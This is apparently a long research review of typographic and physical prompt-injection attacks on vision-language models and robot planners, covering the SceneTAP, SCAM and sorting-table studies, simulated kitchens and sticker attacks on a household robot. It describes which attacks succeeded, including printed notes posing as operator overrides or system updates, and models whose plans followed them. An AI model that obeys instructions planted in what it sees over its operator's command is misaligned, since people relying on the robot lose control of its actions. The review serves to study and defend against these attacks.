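In *SceneTAP*, Cao, Xing and colleagues (2024) tested words that might plausibly belong in the scene, unlike a sticky note that reads "taxi" beside a clock, which looks odd to a person. Their software uses GPT-4o to choose a wrong answer to a given question about a picture, and an image generator then paints that word onto a surface where writing could appear. For comparison, the team also placed a word in the centre of the image or in its margin.

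The tests covered GPT-4o and three open models, LLaVA-1.5, InstructBLIP and MiniGPT-v2. Some questions offered two options, and the added word pointed to the wrong one. Others were open-ended questions about driving scenes or photographs in general. The table gives the attack success rate in percent for two of the models.

| Question | GPT-4o: no word / centre / SceneTAP | LLaVA-1.5: no word / centre / SceneTAP |
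|---|---|---|
| Naming an object (two options) | 0.2 / 6.4 / 7.8 | 1.2 / 43.8 / 39.4 |
| Colour and other attributes (two options) | 3.1 / 10.8 / 14.9 | 10.8 / 19.5 / 28.2 |
| Counting (two options) | 2.4 / 6.8 / 15.3 | 16.3 / 46.1 / 65.0 |
| Common sense (two options) | 6.6 / 26.0 / 39.0 | 9.7 / 42.9 / 44.3 |
| Driving scenes (open) | 47.1 / 50.9 / 73.4 | 65.6 / 68.3 / 80.0 |
| General photographs (open) | 35.6 / 39.8 / 52.4 | 27.4 / 32.6 / 55.4 |

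The first figure in each cell is the "success rate" with no word in the picture. For GPT-4o on driving scenes it is 47.1%, even though Cao and colleagues define success as the model giving the added word as its answer. The measure evidently includes ordinary mistakes, so the effect of the word is the increase over the first figure. In this example, the increase is 26 points.

GPT-4o was hard to mislead about what an object was. The painted word added fewer than eight points on those questions, but 32 on the common-sense questions. A robot has to answer both kinds of question when it names the things on a table and then decides what to do with them, and the second kind may be more vulnerable. Some of the effect of the plain word in the centre may come from the word covering part of the object. Cao and colleagues raise this objection to earlier work, and *SCAM* avoids the problem by leaving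 a blank note in place.

In a smaller experiment, they added four types of word to the pictures for 100 questions that LLaVA-1.5 had answered correctly. Words that were plausible answers and also fitted the scene misled it most often, and words that were neither misled it least. *SCAM* deliberately used words unrelated to the object, so it may understate how often a believable wrong label, such as a lemonade label on a bottle of cleaning fluid, misleads a model.

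Cao and colleagues printed some of the words, stuck them up in four scenes and took new photographs. The printed words could still mislead the models, including GPT-4o. They give no success rate, and one could not be estimated from four chosen examples. *SCAM* is much better evidence of how often physical writing misleads a model.

Neither study tested a model released in 2026. The newest in *SCAM* is the May 2025 version of Claude Sonnet 4, and its version of GPT-4o dates from August 2024. These two did much better than the small open models, so later models may well do better still on the same photographs, but that is a guess from a trend. A robot that runs its own small model, to save time or work without an internet connection, may be closer to the middle of the *SCAM* table than to the bottom.

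### Logos and pictures of objects

There is much less evidence on misleading images without words. In *Web Artifact Attacks Disrupt Vision Language Models*, Qraitem, Teterwak and colleagues (2025) tested graphics such as logos, with and without lettering, as well as text that doesn't spell out the wrong answer. They took about 87,000 candidates from a collection of captioned web images, kept those that changed a model's answers most, and pasted them into new photographs.

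Some of the graphics that influenced models' answers had a loose visual link to those answers. Brown logos made models more likely to report brown hair, and red and white designs made them more likely to name Japan as the country in the photograph. Qraitem and colleagues attribute this to web images in which logos and certain subjects often appear together.

Their measure of success is stricter than the one in *SceneTAP*. For each photograph, they also tested the model with a plain patch covering the same area as the graphic. They counted a success only if the model answered correctly with the patch and gave the intended wrong answer with the graphic. This excludes cases in which the graphic caused an error merely by hiding something important.

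On its own, text was the most effective type, with success rates of up to 90%. Graphics with lettering came next, and graphics without it were the weakest. Combinations of text and graphics came close to 100% in some cases. CLIP was the easiest to mislead, while SigLIP and LLaVA did somewhat better. The largest of three encoders was also the most vulnerable to text. This seems to conflict with *SCAM*, which found no link between size and vulnerability, but that encoder also had the smallest patches, and *SCAM* did find a link with patch size.

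These rates are a poor guide to the effect of an ordinary logo on a box, because they describe the most effective items from a search through tens of thousands. The photographs also didn't involve household objects or a physical logo in front of a camera. The models had to judge a person's age or gender, whether someone was smiling, the type of aircraft, or the country in a photograph.

These experiments also don't cover the cereal box with a life-sized banana on the front. There is reason to expect CLIP-style models to have trouble with it, since Goh and colleagues found neurons in CLIP that respond to both drawings and photographs of the same thing. But that evidence concerns individual neurons, not how often a robot would list a banana. *SCAM* has a design that would suit this question well. Researchers could photograph the box, paint over the banana in the colour of the cardboard, and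 count how often "banana" disappears from the list. Such a test would still leave out depth information. AutoRT's robots carried a depth sensor, which might help distinguish a flat, printed banana from a real one.

### What a forced choice between two names leaves out

Two-option tests make it easy to score thousands of answers, but a robot rarely chooses between exactly two names. For a CLIP-style model, some algebra shows what difference the length of the list makes. Let s_o be the similarity score for the object's true name and s_w the score for the word on the label. With two names, the program is wrong whenever s_w is greater than s_o. With a longer list that contains both, it names the object after the label only if s_w beats every other score too, and it is wrong whenever any score beats s_o. So for the same photographs, leaving ties aside:

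share named after the label (long list) ≤ error rate (two names) ≤ share misnamed in any way (long list)

Suppose, using invented numbers, that the blade with the "toy" sticker scores 0.25 for "knife", 0.26 for "toy" and 0.28 for "sticker". The program records a toy if "knife" and "toy" are the only options, but a sticker if all three are available. The two-option test overstates how often the robot will accept the label and understates how often it will miss the knife.

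In *Typographic Attacks in a Multi-Image Setting*, Wang, Zhao and Larson (2025) took 30,940 ImageNet photographs that a CLIP-style model had named correctly, added single words by computer, and had the model choose again from all 1,000 classes. In a fair number of cases, the new answer was neither the object nor the added word. The effect varied greatly between words, and they classed a word as highly effective if the model chose it for more than 20% of the photographs. In *SCAM*, a model with the same design and training data chose the computer-added word for 44% of photographs when the only alternative was the object's name. The two tests also used different photographs and placed the words differently, so the number of options can't fully explain the difference in results.

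The two-option question also restricts what an answering model can report. A model free to write a sentence could correctly describe "a knife labelled 'toy'", but here it must choose one word, even if it has recognised both the knife and the label. The label's word appears in both the picture and the question. Some of the errors in *SCAM* may therefore come from models that had recognised the object.

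The results in *SceneTAP* support this only in part. Averaged over the four models, a word in the centre of the picture raised the success rate from 12% to 29% on two-option questions, but only from 47% to 48% on open ones. Words that fitted the scene, though, raised it by 15 points even on open questions. For GPT-4o, the increase was about 22 points on open questions and 16 on two-option questions. The two sets of questions covered different subjects, so this isn't a fair test of the format, but it does show that the problem isn't just an effect of multiple choice.

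Asking the same model about the same photograph in both ways would give better evidence. Qraitem and colleagues did something related when they asked LLaVA to describe any writing or graphics in the image as part of its answer. For CLIP, they instead added a description of the graphic to the phrases. These changes lowered the attacks' success rates by up to 15%. So describing the label separately seems to help, unlike the general warning in *SCAM*, but most of the effect remained.

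Robots can also impose a forced choice. A program that names objects from a prewritten list has no entry for a knife with a misleading label. Even a model that answers in words may have to be brief. In most AutoRT episodes, only a few object names reached the model that proposed tasks, so a note about a misleading label would be lost unless it fit into an object's name.

Tests on photographs also can't show whether a robot would act on the error. *SCAM* counts a clock called "taxi" and a knife called "toy" as one mistake each. A robot with one arm is unlikely to propose picking up a taxi, and a filter that checks whether tasks are feasible should reject the idea. The same filter would accept "pick up the toy", even though the object is a knife. Dangerous errors of this kind could be much rarer than errors overall, and none of these studies measured how often they occur. Measuring that would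 require an experiment in which the model names the object and then plans a task based on that name.

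## Tests of planners: when a printed note changes the robot's plan

A test of a planner can show what a robot would try to do with the things it sees. Several groups ran such tests, or similar ones, in 2026. Most of the text they used was in-scene instructions, so their results apply less directly to false labels.

### Twenty notes on a sorting table

Samarakoon, Muthugala and colleagues (2026), in *Hijacking Robots with a Piece of Paper*, gave three models photographs of a real table and asked each to plan one step of a sorting task. (The study also appears under the title *Physical Prompt Injection against VLM Planners for Robotic Manipulation*.) The table held plastic fruit and vegetables and three baskets, a blue one for fruit, a green one for vegetables and a red one for everything else. The team had already put some fruit in the blue basket and some vegetables in the green one, so the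 rule was visible in the photographs.

Every photograph also showed one printed note, always just below the row of baskets. Twenty of the notes were attacks, five of each type:

- Generic signs looked like ordinary workplace labels, such as a name for a collection point or a basket.
- Rule changes gave a different rule for sorting.
- Claims of authority took the form of messages from the system, the operator or a safety procedure.
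- Contradictions went against the command, for example by ruling out the correct basket or asking for a different item.

The remaining note, "Have a nice day!", was a control. If it had changed the plans too, the presence of any writing at all could have explained the results.

The operator's command came in three versions. One asked the robot to place a fruit in the blue basket, and another asked for a banana in the blue basket. The last one stated the whole sorting rule and told the robot to begin with a fruit. A fruit in the blue basket was therefore always correct. The team also arranged the table in three ways, which gives

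21 notes × 3 layouts × 3 commands × 3 models × 10 repeats = 5,670 trials

In each trial, the model returned the item to pick up, the basket, a short list of steps and a brief explanation. An attack counted as successful only if both the item and the basket matched what the note called for. This measure is fairly strict, because an unrelated mistake would usually not produce that result.

For each model, the study is closer to a test of twenty notes under three commands than to 1,800 independent attacks. The team set the models' temperature, which controls how random their answers are, to zero, so the ten repeats mostly capture small leftover variation. Changing the layout also made little difference.

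### Which notes worked

Across all attack notes, the success rate was 27.0% for GPT-4o, 29.4% for Gemini 2.5 Flash and 5.0% for Qwen3-VL-32B, an open model from Alibaba. With the control note, it was zero for all three models. The table gives the rates in percent for each command, in the order fruit, banana, full rule.

| Type of note | GPT-4o | Gemini 2.5 Flash | Qwen3-VL-32B |
|---|---|---|---|
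| Generic sign | 0 / 0 / 0 | 0 / 0 / 0 | 0 / 0 / 0 |
| Rule change | 0 / 0 / 20.0 | 0 / 0 / 38.0 | 0 / 0 / 6.0 |
| Claim of authority | 56.7 / 80.0 / 80.0 | 62.7 / 67.3 / 80.0 | 13.3 / 6.0 / 12.7 |
| Contradiction | 20.0 / 40.0 / 27.3 | 22.7 / 35.3 / 46.7 | 7.3 / 5.3 / 9.3 |
| All attack notes | 19.2 / 30.0 / 31.8 | 21.3 / 25.7 / 41.2 | 5.2 / 2.8 / 7.0 |

The overall rates depend on the mix of notes. Leaving out the generic signs would raise GPT-4o's rate from 27% to 36%, and keeping only the claims of authority would raise it to 72%. Someone who wanted to misdirect a robot would choose the notes that work, so the rates for claims of authority are a better guide to that threat than the overall rates.

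Despite its low average, Qwen was vulnerable to a note written as an order from the operator. That note's success rate averaged 80% across the three models, so even if it worked every time on GPT-4o and Gemini, it must have worked at least about 40% of the time on Qwen. Success rates for other notes differed widely between models. A fake system update succeeded in 86% of trials with GPT-4o and 68% with Gemini, but 2% with Qwen. A note that asked for a different item worked every time on Gemini under the two shorter commands, but never on GPT-4o or Qwen.

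The complete failure of the generic signs is reassuring only for a narrow case. Samarakoon and colleagues attribute the failure to the command, which always specified the destination, either by name or through the rule. The position of the signs may also have mattered. People normally put a basket's label on the basket, but these signs lay below the whole row, so it was often unclear which basket a sign referred to. The result gives little reason to think that a wrong label on the basket itself would also fail.

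Stating the full sorting rule in the command made the models more vulnerable to notes that changed the rule. These notes never worked with the shorter commands, but with the full rule they succeeded in 38% of trials on Gemini and 20% on GPT-4o. The team attributes this to the explicit rule giving the note something to replace. A model told to put a banana in the blue basket doesn't need a sorting rule, so a new one doesn't affect its plan.

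This explanation fits the rule-change notes well, but it doesn't account for all the differences between commands. For GPT-4o, most of the overall increase came between the fruit command and the banana command, neither of which states a rule. Contradictions worked less well on GPT-4o with the full-rule command than with the banana command. That command is also longer and leaves the model to work out the destination, and the experiment can't separate the effects of those differences from the effect of the rule itself.

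### Did the models "knowingly" follow the notes?

The model's explanation referred to the note in 99.9% of the 1,105 successful attacks. Samarakoon and colleagues conclude that the models read the note and were "knowingly deferring to it", rather than being fooled by hidden text. In one of their examples, Gemini's explanation mentions the original task and then includes a statement that an operator override takes precedence.

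The experiment shows that the notes changed the plans, because replacing the control note with an attack note, with everything else the same, changed the chosen basket. This evidence comes from comparing the photographs and would be just as strong if the models had given no explanations. The explanations are meant to show how the note had its effect, but they are weak evidence of that.

One reason the explanation may not show how the model chose the basket is that the team's template asked for it last, after the item, the basket and the steps. A language model writes from beginning to end, so in the visible reply it had already named the basket when it began the explanation. The model may have weighed the note against the command, or the note may have influenced the choice in some other way and the model then wrote an explanation that fitted it. The explanation would be the same in either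 case. A better test would ask for the explanation first, then alter it to see whether the basket changed.

The method of sorting the explanations is also crude. A program searched them for words such as "sign", "override" and "despite", and for distinctive phrases from each note. This can detect that an explanation mentions the note, but not whether the model distinguished the note's author from the model's operator. The word "knowingly" seems to require that distinction, and the template did not tell the models that notes on the table might come from someone other than the operator.

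Models also mentioned notes that they did not follow. Among failed attacks, the explanation mentioned and rejected the note in 11.2% of trials with GPT-4o, 29.6% with Gemini and 20.2% with Qwen. These figures make it possible to work out how often a model followed a note that it had mentioned:

share followed = successes that mention the note ÷ all trials that mention the note

The result is about 77% for GPT-4o, 58% for Gemini and 21% for Qwen. By the study's counts, Qwen rejected most of the notes it mentioned. Samarakoon and colleagues argue that Qwen's success rate is low because it attends less to writing in the scene, and that it complies 100% of the time when it mentions a note. But 100% is the share of Qwen's successes that mention the note.

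Inattention could still partly explain Qwen's resistance, since the model didn't mention the note in four-fifths of the failed attacks on Qwen. But it had been asked for a brief explanation, so it may have read notes it didn't mention. The study therefore supports the more modest conclusion that the models could read the notes and that what the notes said affected the plan. It doesn't establish whether Qwen overlooks such notes or reads them but doesn't follow them, and the answer would affect how well its resistance holds up against larger or more prominent writing.

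The photographs came from a real robot's workspace, but no robot carried out the plans, so the study measures the planner alone, without later steps that might stop a bad plan or fail to execute it. (The team also tested three ways to reduce the success rate.) The models are also older than those of late 2026. Newer ones may be better at giving priority to the operator, but they may also read more of what is on the table, so the success rate could be lower or higher with them.

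### Three more studies, and why their rates differ

A study from January tested text on everyday objects, such as a paper bag, with ten models from OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and Meta. Ling, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Physical Prompt Injection Attacks on Large Vision–Language Models*, assumed that the attacker could not see what the user had asked. They showed the models views from two simulators, one of city streets and one of building interiors, and asked them to answer questions, plan tasks or choose directions. (Six of the models also steered a real ground vehicle, where the attacks succeeded in 80% to 98% of trials.)

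Attack success rates on the simulated planning tasks ranged from 16% for Claude 3.5 Haiku to 98% for two Gemini models. GPT-4o's rates were 88% outdoors and 92% indoors, more than three times its average on the sorting table. The definition of success probably explains part of that gap. Ling and colleagues counted an attack as successful if the reply contained a target word from the text, so a plan that quoted the text only to reject it would count, although the robot would do nothing wrong. The team had also screened its texts in advance, and getting a model to produce one word is easier than getting it to put a particular item in a particular basket.

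The same study also tested how legible the text has to be. In the street simulator, the success rate for GPT-4o was 92% when the object with the text filled 13% of the image and 8% when it filled 3%. Ten volunteers rated legibility on a five-point scale, and their score fell from 5 to 2 over the same change in size. When the text was rotated 45 degrees, the volunteers still gave it the highest score, but success rates across the six models in this test dropped to between 34% and 65%. A crooked note could therefore be clear to someone in the room but have much less effect on a robot than a straight one.

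Li and Chen (2026) tested scene descriptions rather than plans in their February study, *Extended to Reality*. They placed whiteboards, notes and billboards in three virtual scenes and asked a model to explain what it saw. They used text instructing the model to misidentify the place, for example to call an office a library. The attack succeeded in 57.5% to 66.5% of frames, depending on the model and the camera's route. A program chose each object's position for its effect on the answer, so these rates apply to well-placed text.

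Li and Chen then repeated the test in a real office, a home and a neighbourhood, where people wrote the text on physical objects. The attack succeeded in 55.8% of frames with GPT-4o mini and 52.3% with Gemini 2.0 Flash. The 216 frames include blurred, rotated and otherwise altered copies of the original photographs, so there are far fewer separate scenes. Still, the success rates were only around ten points lower than in the virtual scenes, and physical writing evidently has much the same effect as simulated writing when a model has to describe a place.

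Their scoring is more careful to separate quoting the text from being influenced by it. A second model sorted the answers into four groups: those that followed the instruction, those that presented the false content as part of the scene, those that only reported the text, and those that showed no trace of it. Only the first two groups counted as successes. If an answer described an office and added that a whiteboard in it mentioned a library, this scheme would count it as a failure, while a check for the word "library" could count it as a success.

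*When Prompts Control Robots* (Nagaraja, Bagari and Bahsi, 2026) is the study closest to a complete robot. It used a simulated kitchen and a planner called LLaMAR, with GPT-4o mini making the decisions. The system could not read text in the scene, so the researchers added the attack text directly to the planner's list of observations, as though the robot had read it from a sign or label. They call the resulting rates an upper bound because a real camera would misread some of the text.

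In the main test, the robot's task was to put bread, lettuce and a tomato in the fridge, and the attacker wanted it to break a mug and an egg. Nagaraja and colleagues define the success rate as the share of the attacker's actions that the simulator carried out, averaged over five runs. A rate of 50% could therefore mean that the robot broke one of the two objects in every run.

A plain order to break the objects had a rate of 20% when it appeared among the observations and 50% when it appeared in the operator's instruction, so the order's source seems to have had some effect on the model. That difference disappeared when the text claimed authority (50% in both places) or gave a false reason for breaking the objects (70% among the observations and 60% in the instruction). With only five runs in each condition, the small differences mean little, but the loss of the gap is consistent with the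 results from the sorting table.

Longer attacks were harder to carry out. The team also tried to make the robot put a knife in the microwave, which takes four actions in the right order. With text among the observations, this attack succeeded 15% of the time on average across three kinds of wording, compared with 63% for breaking the two objects. One planning module read only the operator's instruction and kept producing steps for the real task, which may have led the robot to return to it. The sorting study involved only a single placement, so its rates may overstate the risk for longer sequences.

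Nagaraja and colleagues then tested kitchens where a single call to the model chose the actions for more than one robot. When the attack text appeared only in the first robot's observations, the second robot carried out some of the attacker's actions in all five runs. The first robot never did so when the text appeared only in the second robot's observations. The team attributes the difference to the order of the prompt. The rates are uncertain, since a repeat of the first condition gave three runs out of five.

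In a later experiment, the team gave each robot a separate call to the model and wrote a false story about contamination that related to the second robot's task. The story reached that robot through a shared memory. In four of five runs, the robot's reasoning repeated the story, but it carried out the attacker's action in only one of those four. In the other three, it kept putting food in the fridge and described this as protection from contamination. A model can repeat a false story in its explanation without changing its plan, which is another reason not to assume that a note caused an action because the model mentioned it.

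| Study | Where the text appeared | What counted as success | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Samarakoon and colleagues | A printed note in photographs of a real table | The planned item and basket matched the note | 5.0–29.4%, by model |
| Ling and colleagues, planning only | Objects in simulated streets and interiors | The reply contained a target word | 16–98%, by model and simulator |
| Li and Chen, virtual scenes | Objects in an office, a home and a neighbourhood | The description followed the text or absorbed its false content | 57.5–66.5%, by model and route |
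| Nagaraja and colleagues, main test | The planner's observations, with no camera reading | Share of the attacker's two actions carried out | 20–70%, by type of wording |

A higher rate in the table does not mean a more dangerous attack. The sorting study has the lowest rates partly because it included signs that never worked and required a specific plan. Of the four studies, it gives the best evidence on how printed notes affect a planner's choice of action. Only the kitchen study's success rate counts actions carried out, and those were in a simulator. Ling and colleagues scored the model's reply, even in the trials with a real vehicle.

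### Obeying a note and believing a label

Notes and labels can cause two different errors. The model's plan may carry out a note's instruction even though the instruction did not come from the operator. The model may also treat a false label's content as a fact about the scene.

Suppose an operator asks a robot to put the toys in the toy box, and a craft-knife blade with a "toy" sticker is on the table. A model that labels the blade a toy because of the sticker will plan to put it in the box. It has followed only the operator's command, but its description of the table is wrong. Now suppose the blade has no sticker, but there is a note on the table with an instruction to put the blade in the toy box. A model can describe the blade correctly and still include that step in its plan.

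The blade ends up in the same place both times, but different checks would catch the two errors. Asking the model to name the object would reveal that the sticker had made it misidentify the blade, but not that it had followed the note. Comparing the plan with the command would reveal the extra step that came from the note, but probably not the sticker's effect, since putting a "toy" in the toy box is what the operator wanted.

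GPT-4o's results suggest that a model can rarely misname objects and still follow misleading written instructions when planning. In the *SCAM* photographs, it named the object correctly 96.8% of the time despite a handwritten wrong word. On the sorting table, notes that claimed authority succeeded in 72% of its trials. The two studies used different images and tasks, and may have used different versions of the model, so the size of the gap is not meaningful.

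Li and Chen's comparison is more direct because they varied the wording within one experiment. With GPT-4o mini, an explicit order to misidentify the place succeeded 66.9% of the time, compared with 44.6% for text that only implied the wrong place, much as a false label would. The order also contained the false name, so some of its successes may have come from the model treating that name as true rather than following the order. The 22-point difference is best read as a rough measure of what an order adds to a false cue.

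The difference between the 44.6% and the sorting table, where generic signs never worked, probably comes from the instructions the models were given. Li and Chen asked an open question that did not contradict the false cue. On the sorting table, the operator had already fixed the destination, so a sign that merely suggested a different one conflicted with a clear command. False cues may matter most for details that the operator has left unspecified.

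Some notes combine the two errors. One of the sorting notes contained the false claim that the correct basket was out of service. In a successful trial with this note, GPT-4o's explanation was that the robot could not perform the requested action and would therefore use another basket. If that explanation is accurate, the model treated the false claim as true and then followed the command as best it could, without ranking the note above its operator. Samarakoon and colleagues class the note as a claim of authority, but it could still mislead a model that took orders only from its operator.

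A similar case occurred in the simulated kitchen. Text that falsely reported a fault in the fridge and redirected the food elsewhere left the robot stuck in nine of ten runs, and it completed neither its own task nor the attacker's version. Nagaraja and colleagues interpret this as a robot that accepts that the fridge is broken but can't carry out the alternative. Ignoring all such reports would be a poor solution because people also put up honest notices about broken appliances. A kitchen robot should stop loading a dishwasher if somebody has left a note that it leaks.

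## A simulated household robot: from a false label to the wrong object in the gripper

In May 2026, Iranmanesh and Liu traced the effect of a misread word in a camera image through to the object a robot picked up, which none of the planner tests did. They put stickers with the names of household objects into simulated homes and recorded what a robot picked up when its task was to fetch one of those objects.

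The homes, the objects and most of the robot's software come from a public benchmark introduced in *HomeRobot* (Yenamandra, Khanna and colleagues, 2023). In every task, the robot must move a named object from one piece of furniture to another. A request supplies the names, so this robot does not propose its own tasks. The simulated objects fall into 129 categories, including knives and many kinds of toy.

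### One episode, from camera to gripper

Suppose someone asks the robot to move a cup from a table to a sofa. A sticker with the word "cup" on it is somewhere along the robot's likely route, closer to its starting point than the real cup.

The robot's camera records colour and depth. A detector called DETIC outlines each object in the image and gives it a provisional name. The program crops the colour image around each outlined object, and a CLIP model scores how well each crop matches the request. If the highest-scoring object scores above 0.28, the program labels it as the cup and discards DETIC's name. It keeps DETIC's outline and the depth readings, so the robot has the right position for the object even if the new label is wrong.

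Next, the program uses the depth readings to locate the object in a semantic map of 5 cm cells, and writes the new name into the cells it occupies. A simple control program then runs four stages: go to the object, pick it up, go to the destination, and put it down. It looks up its target in the map, so if the map has a cup where the sticker is, the robot drives to the sticker, picks it up and carries it to the sofa.

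In this robot, CLIP compares many objects with one name, whereas in the tests on photographs it chose the best of several names for one object. If a crop of a knife scores above 0.28 for "cup", the program treats the knife as the cup. The crop might match "knife" much better, but the program never computes the score for "knife".

### Why moving the cut-off doesn't help

Iranmanesh and Liu chose the cut-off using scores from episodes without stickers. Objects other than the target scored between 0.17 and 0.25, with those most similar to the target near the top of that range. Visible targets scored between 0.28 and 0.30. With a cut-off below 0.25, the robot would accept some wrong objects, and with one above 0.30 it would never accept a target.

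They argue that no cut-off can admit targets and keep out stickers, because a sticker with the target's name scores in the same range as the target. For a cut-off θ to work, two conditions must hold:

score of the target > θ

score of the sticker ≤ θ

Both are possible only if the sticker scores lower than the target. The argument therefore depends on the stickers' scores, which the paper does not list. Iranmanesh and Liu reason that the scores must be comparable because the sticker and the request contain the same words. But CLIP compares those words with two different images, one of a cup and one of the word "cup", so the two scores need not be equal.

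Many stickers scored above 0.28, so the 0.28 cut-off failed to exclude them. The results don't show how many scored above 0.30. If most did, an upper limit might catch some of them, since a crop that matches the request better than any real cup does could be a picture of the word. An upper limit would not catch stickers that scored between 0.28 and 0.30.

The paper also calls 0.28 the "unique viable point", but by its own figures a cut-off of 0.26 or 0.27 would have separated targets from ordinary objects equally well, because no score fell between 0.25 and 0.28. Those lower cut-offs would also have accepted any sticker that scored just under 0.28. Since 0.28 was about the strictest value that still accepted the targets, it probably did not inflate the attack's success.

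### What happened in the 59 usable episodes

The benchmark's validation set has 1,199 episodes, and the robot failed most of them without any sticker present.

| Result without a sticker | Episodes | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Did not find the object | 860 | 71.7% |
| Found it but did not pick it up | 159 | 13.3% |
| Picked it up but did not reach the destination | 121 | 10.1% |
| Failed only to put it down | 49 | 4.1% |
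| Completed the task | 10 | 0.8% |

Iranmanesh and Liu tested the attack only on the 59 episodes in the last two rows. If a robot can't find a cup in an ordinary room, its failure to bring the cup is not evidence that a sticker misled it.

Such a low completion rate is normal for this benchmark. Yenamandra and colleagues report that the original robots completed 0.4% to 0.6% of simulated tasks when they relied on DETIC, and 5% to 15% when the simulator supplied correct names and outlines. *HomeRobot Open Vocabulary Mobile Manipulation Challenge 2023 Participant Report (Team KuzHum)* (Kuzma, Humennyy and Partsey, 2024) reports a sevenfold improvement over one baseline, a gain of 2.4 percentage points, which implies a final rate of about 3%. The team's robot came third in a competition based on the benchmark.

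An attack counted as successful if the robot picked up anything other than the target. This happened in 40 of the 59 episodes, or 67.8%. In seven of these, the robot also put the wrong object down at the destination. In the other 33, it carried the wrong object there but failed to put it down, as it had with the right one.

In the remaining 19 episodes, the robot behaved as it had without the sticker. Iranmanesh and Liu conclude that the sticker never scored above the cut-off because of the viewing angle, an obstruction, or a crop that showed too little of it. They do not count how often each cause occurred.

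They describe 67.8% as exact rather than an estimate because they used every episode that qualified. It is exact for these 59 episodes, but as a prediction for similar tasks in other homes, it is an estimate from a small sample, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 55% to 78%. The true uncertainty is larger because the benchmark's validation set has only 12 homes, so many episodes must share a home.

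The rate also applies only to the 59 tasks that the robot could nearly complete. The 40 successes would be about 3% of all 1,199 episodes. A robot that gets lost before it reaches the cup may never reach the sticker either. Better navigation alone could make the attack work more often, because the robot would get that far in more tasks.

### The sticker itself, and three knives

In 37 of the 40 successes, the robot picked up the sticker itself because it bore the name of the requested object. This error differs from that of the blade labelled "toy" because the setup placed a single sticker on a flat surface, such as a table or the floor, and not on another object. Elsewhere, the paper describes an attacker who attaches stickers to other objects. Delivering a sticker would be useless, but not usually dangerous.

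In the other three, the robot picked up a knife that was in front of the sticker. The knife hid only part of the sticker, and DETIC's box around the knife included some of the background, so the crop sent to CLIP contained both the knife and the writing. The crop scored above 0.28 for the requested object, and the program stored the knife under that object's name.

These three cases come closest to the household example. A word in the picture caused a sharp object to be labeled as something else, and the robot picked it up under that label. Even if DETIC had correctly labeled it a knife, the override would have discarded that label.

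The word was on a sticker behind the knife, so the error depended on the robot seeing the two in line. A sticker on the blade would label the knife directly and stay in the crop from any angle that showed its lettering, which might make the error more frequent. The experiment did not test this, so the share of labelled knives that the robot would pick up is unknown. No one chose the knives as targets either. They happened to be in front of the stickers, and the paper does not report what the robot was meant to fetch in those episodes.

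### How a wrong name stays in the map

The program writes a name into the semantic map and reads it on every later cycle without rechecking it. Iranmanesh and Liu compare this to poisoning a cache, a store of earlier results that a computer reuses to save work. In several episodes, the robot scored the sticker above the cut-off early, explored the home for several seconds, and then returned to pick up the sticker.

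The researchers report that in every successful attack the robot grasped its target using the position stored in the map. This follows from the design of the control program, which always gets its target from the map. The sticker was also still in view when the robot picked up the object, so looking again might well have produced the same name. To isolate the effect of the stored name, the researchers would have had to remove the sticker after the robot recorded the name. The study did not include this test, but given the program's design, the robot would probably still have gone to the stored position.

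Storing names also has benefits. When the original robots relied on DETIC, those that built a semantic map found the target in about 29% of episodes, compared with about 22% for those that used a learned navigation policy. With correct names from the simulator, the learned policy did better. Yenamandra and colleagues say the map helps the robot cope with a detector that often misnames small objects. A map can help if the detector's errors vary from one view to the next, but a sticker can cause the same error in every view where the word is legible.

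Some newer robots revise their stored records. *When Multi-Robot Systems Meet Agentic AI* (2026) calls memory management "the hard part" of robot memory, since a robot must continually decide what to refresh or overwrite. *SPARK* (2026) describes a robot that returns to places it has seen and removes or replaces faulty records. This would help if the sticker were gone, but otherwise the robot could read it again and confirm the mistake. *Memory Is Not Ground Truth* (2026), which tested a four-legged Spot robot's memory of objects, found that a second look from nearby often gave the same result as the first. That study concerned objects the robot failed to see, not false labels, but it suggests that two looks from similar positions are not independent checks.

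### Placement, controls and grasping

Iranmanesh and Liu stress that they did not control viewing angles, distances or obstructions. They did not steer the robot past the stickers or tune the lettering. But they placed each sticker where it would be easy to see, on a clear surface facing the robot's expected approach, and made sure the robot would come to it before the real target.

Each sticker also named the exact object requested in that episode, whereas the attacker described in the paper has only a general idea of what people ask such robots to fetch. A sticker that reads "cup" would presumably do little when the request is for a lemon. The 67.8% success rate therefore applies to well-placed stickers with the right word, and an attacker who had to guess the request would succeed less often.

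The study reports no trials with a blank sticker or an unrelated word, so it lacks the kind of control that *SCAM* and the sorting-table study had. The scores provide some indirect evidence, since ordinary objects reached at most 0.25 and a blank sticker would probably have stayed below the cut-off too. The word is very likely why the robot picked up 37 stickers.

For the three knives, the missing control matters more. The paper attributes the early failures in the full set of episodes to the "unmodified agent", which has no CLIP stage. If the runs that selected the 59 episodes also lacked that stage, then both the sticker and the addition of CLIP changed the robot's behaviour. CLIP might have misnamed a knife even with no sticker behind it. Iranmanesh and Liu's explanation, that the writing was visible in the crop, is more plausible, but repeating those three episodes with a blank sticker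 would have tested it.

The simulator also makes picking things up very easy. The end of the arm only has to come within 0.8 metres of a visible object, which then jumps to the gripper. This matters a great deal when the object is a sticker. The physical robot's grasping program looks for a raised part with room for a finger on each side, which a sticker lying flat on a table doesn't have. A real robot might drive to the sticker and then fail to lift it.

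Real robots often fail to grasp even suitable objects, though a knife might be easier to grasp than a sticker. Yenamandra and colleagues tested two control methods in 20 physical trials each, and the robot picked up its target in 35% of trials with one and 45% with the other. Iranmanesh and Liu describe their results as physical failures, but every object and movement was simulated. The evidence that the robot chooses the wrong target is much stronger than the evidence that it lifts that target.

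### Is the original detector immune?

The original robot uses DETIC alone to name objects. Iranmanesh and Liu added the CLIP stage because they expected stickers to have no effect on DETIC. They present the modified robot as a stand-in for other robots that depend on CLIP or similar models.

*World Robot Challenge 2020 -- Partner Robot* (2022) describes one such robot, a tidying robot in which a detector isolates each object and CLIP then names it. *TidyBot* (Wu, Antonova and colleagues, 2023) describes a physical robot that drives up to an object on the floor, takes a close-up image and has CLIP choose from a short list of categories. The robot put away 85% of objects correctly in tests without misleading labels. It names each object just before picking it up, so its main loop has no stored name that could be wrong.

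Iranmanesh and Liu report that they also misled EmbCLIP, another group's CLIP-based navigation system, but they give no success rate for it. *Simple but Effective* (Khandelwal, Weihs and colleagues, 2021) presents EmbCLIP as a system that works without a semantic map. Using CLIP to name objects therefore has clear precedents, but the combination of a CLIP override with a map that keeps the result was Iranmanesh and Liu's own. Their success rate for that combination should not be applied directly to TidyBot or EmbCLIP.

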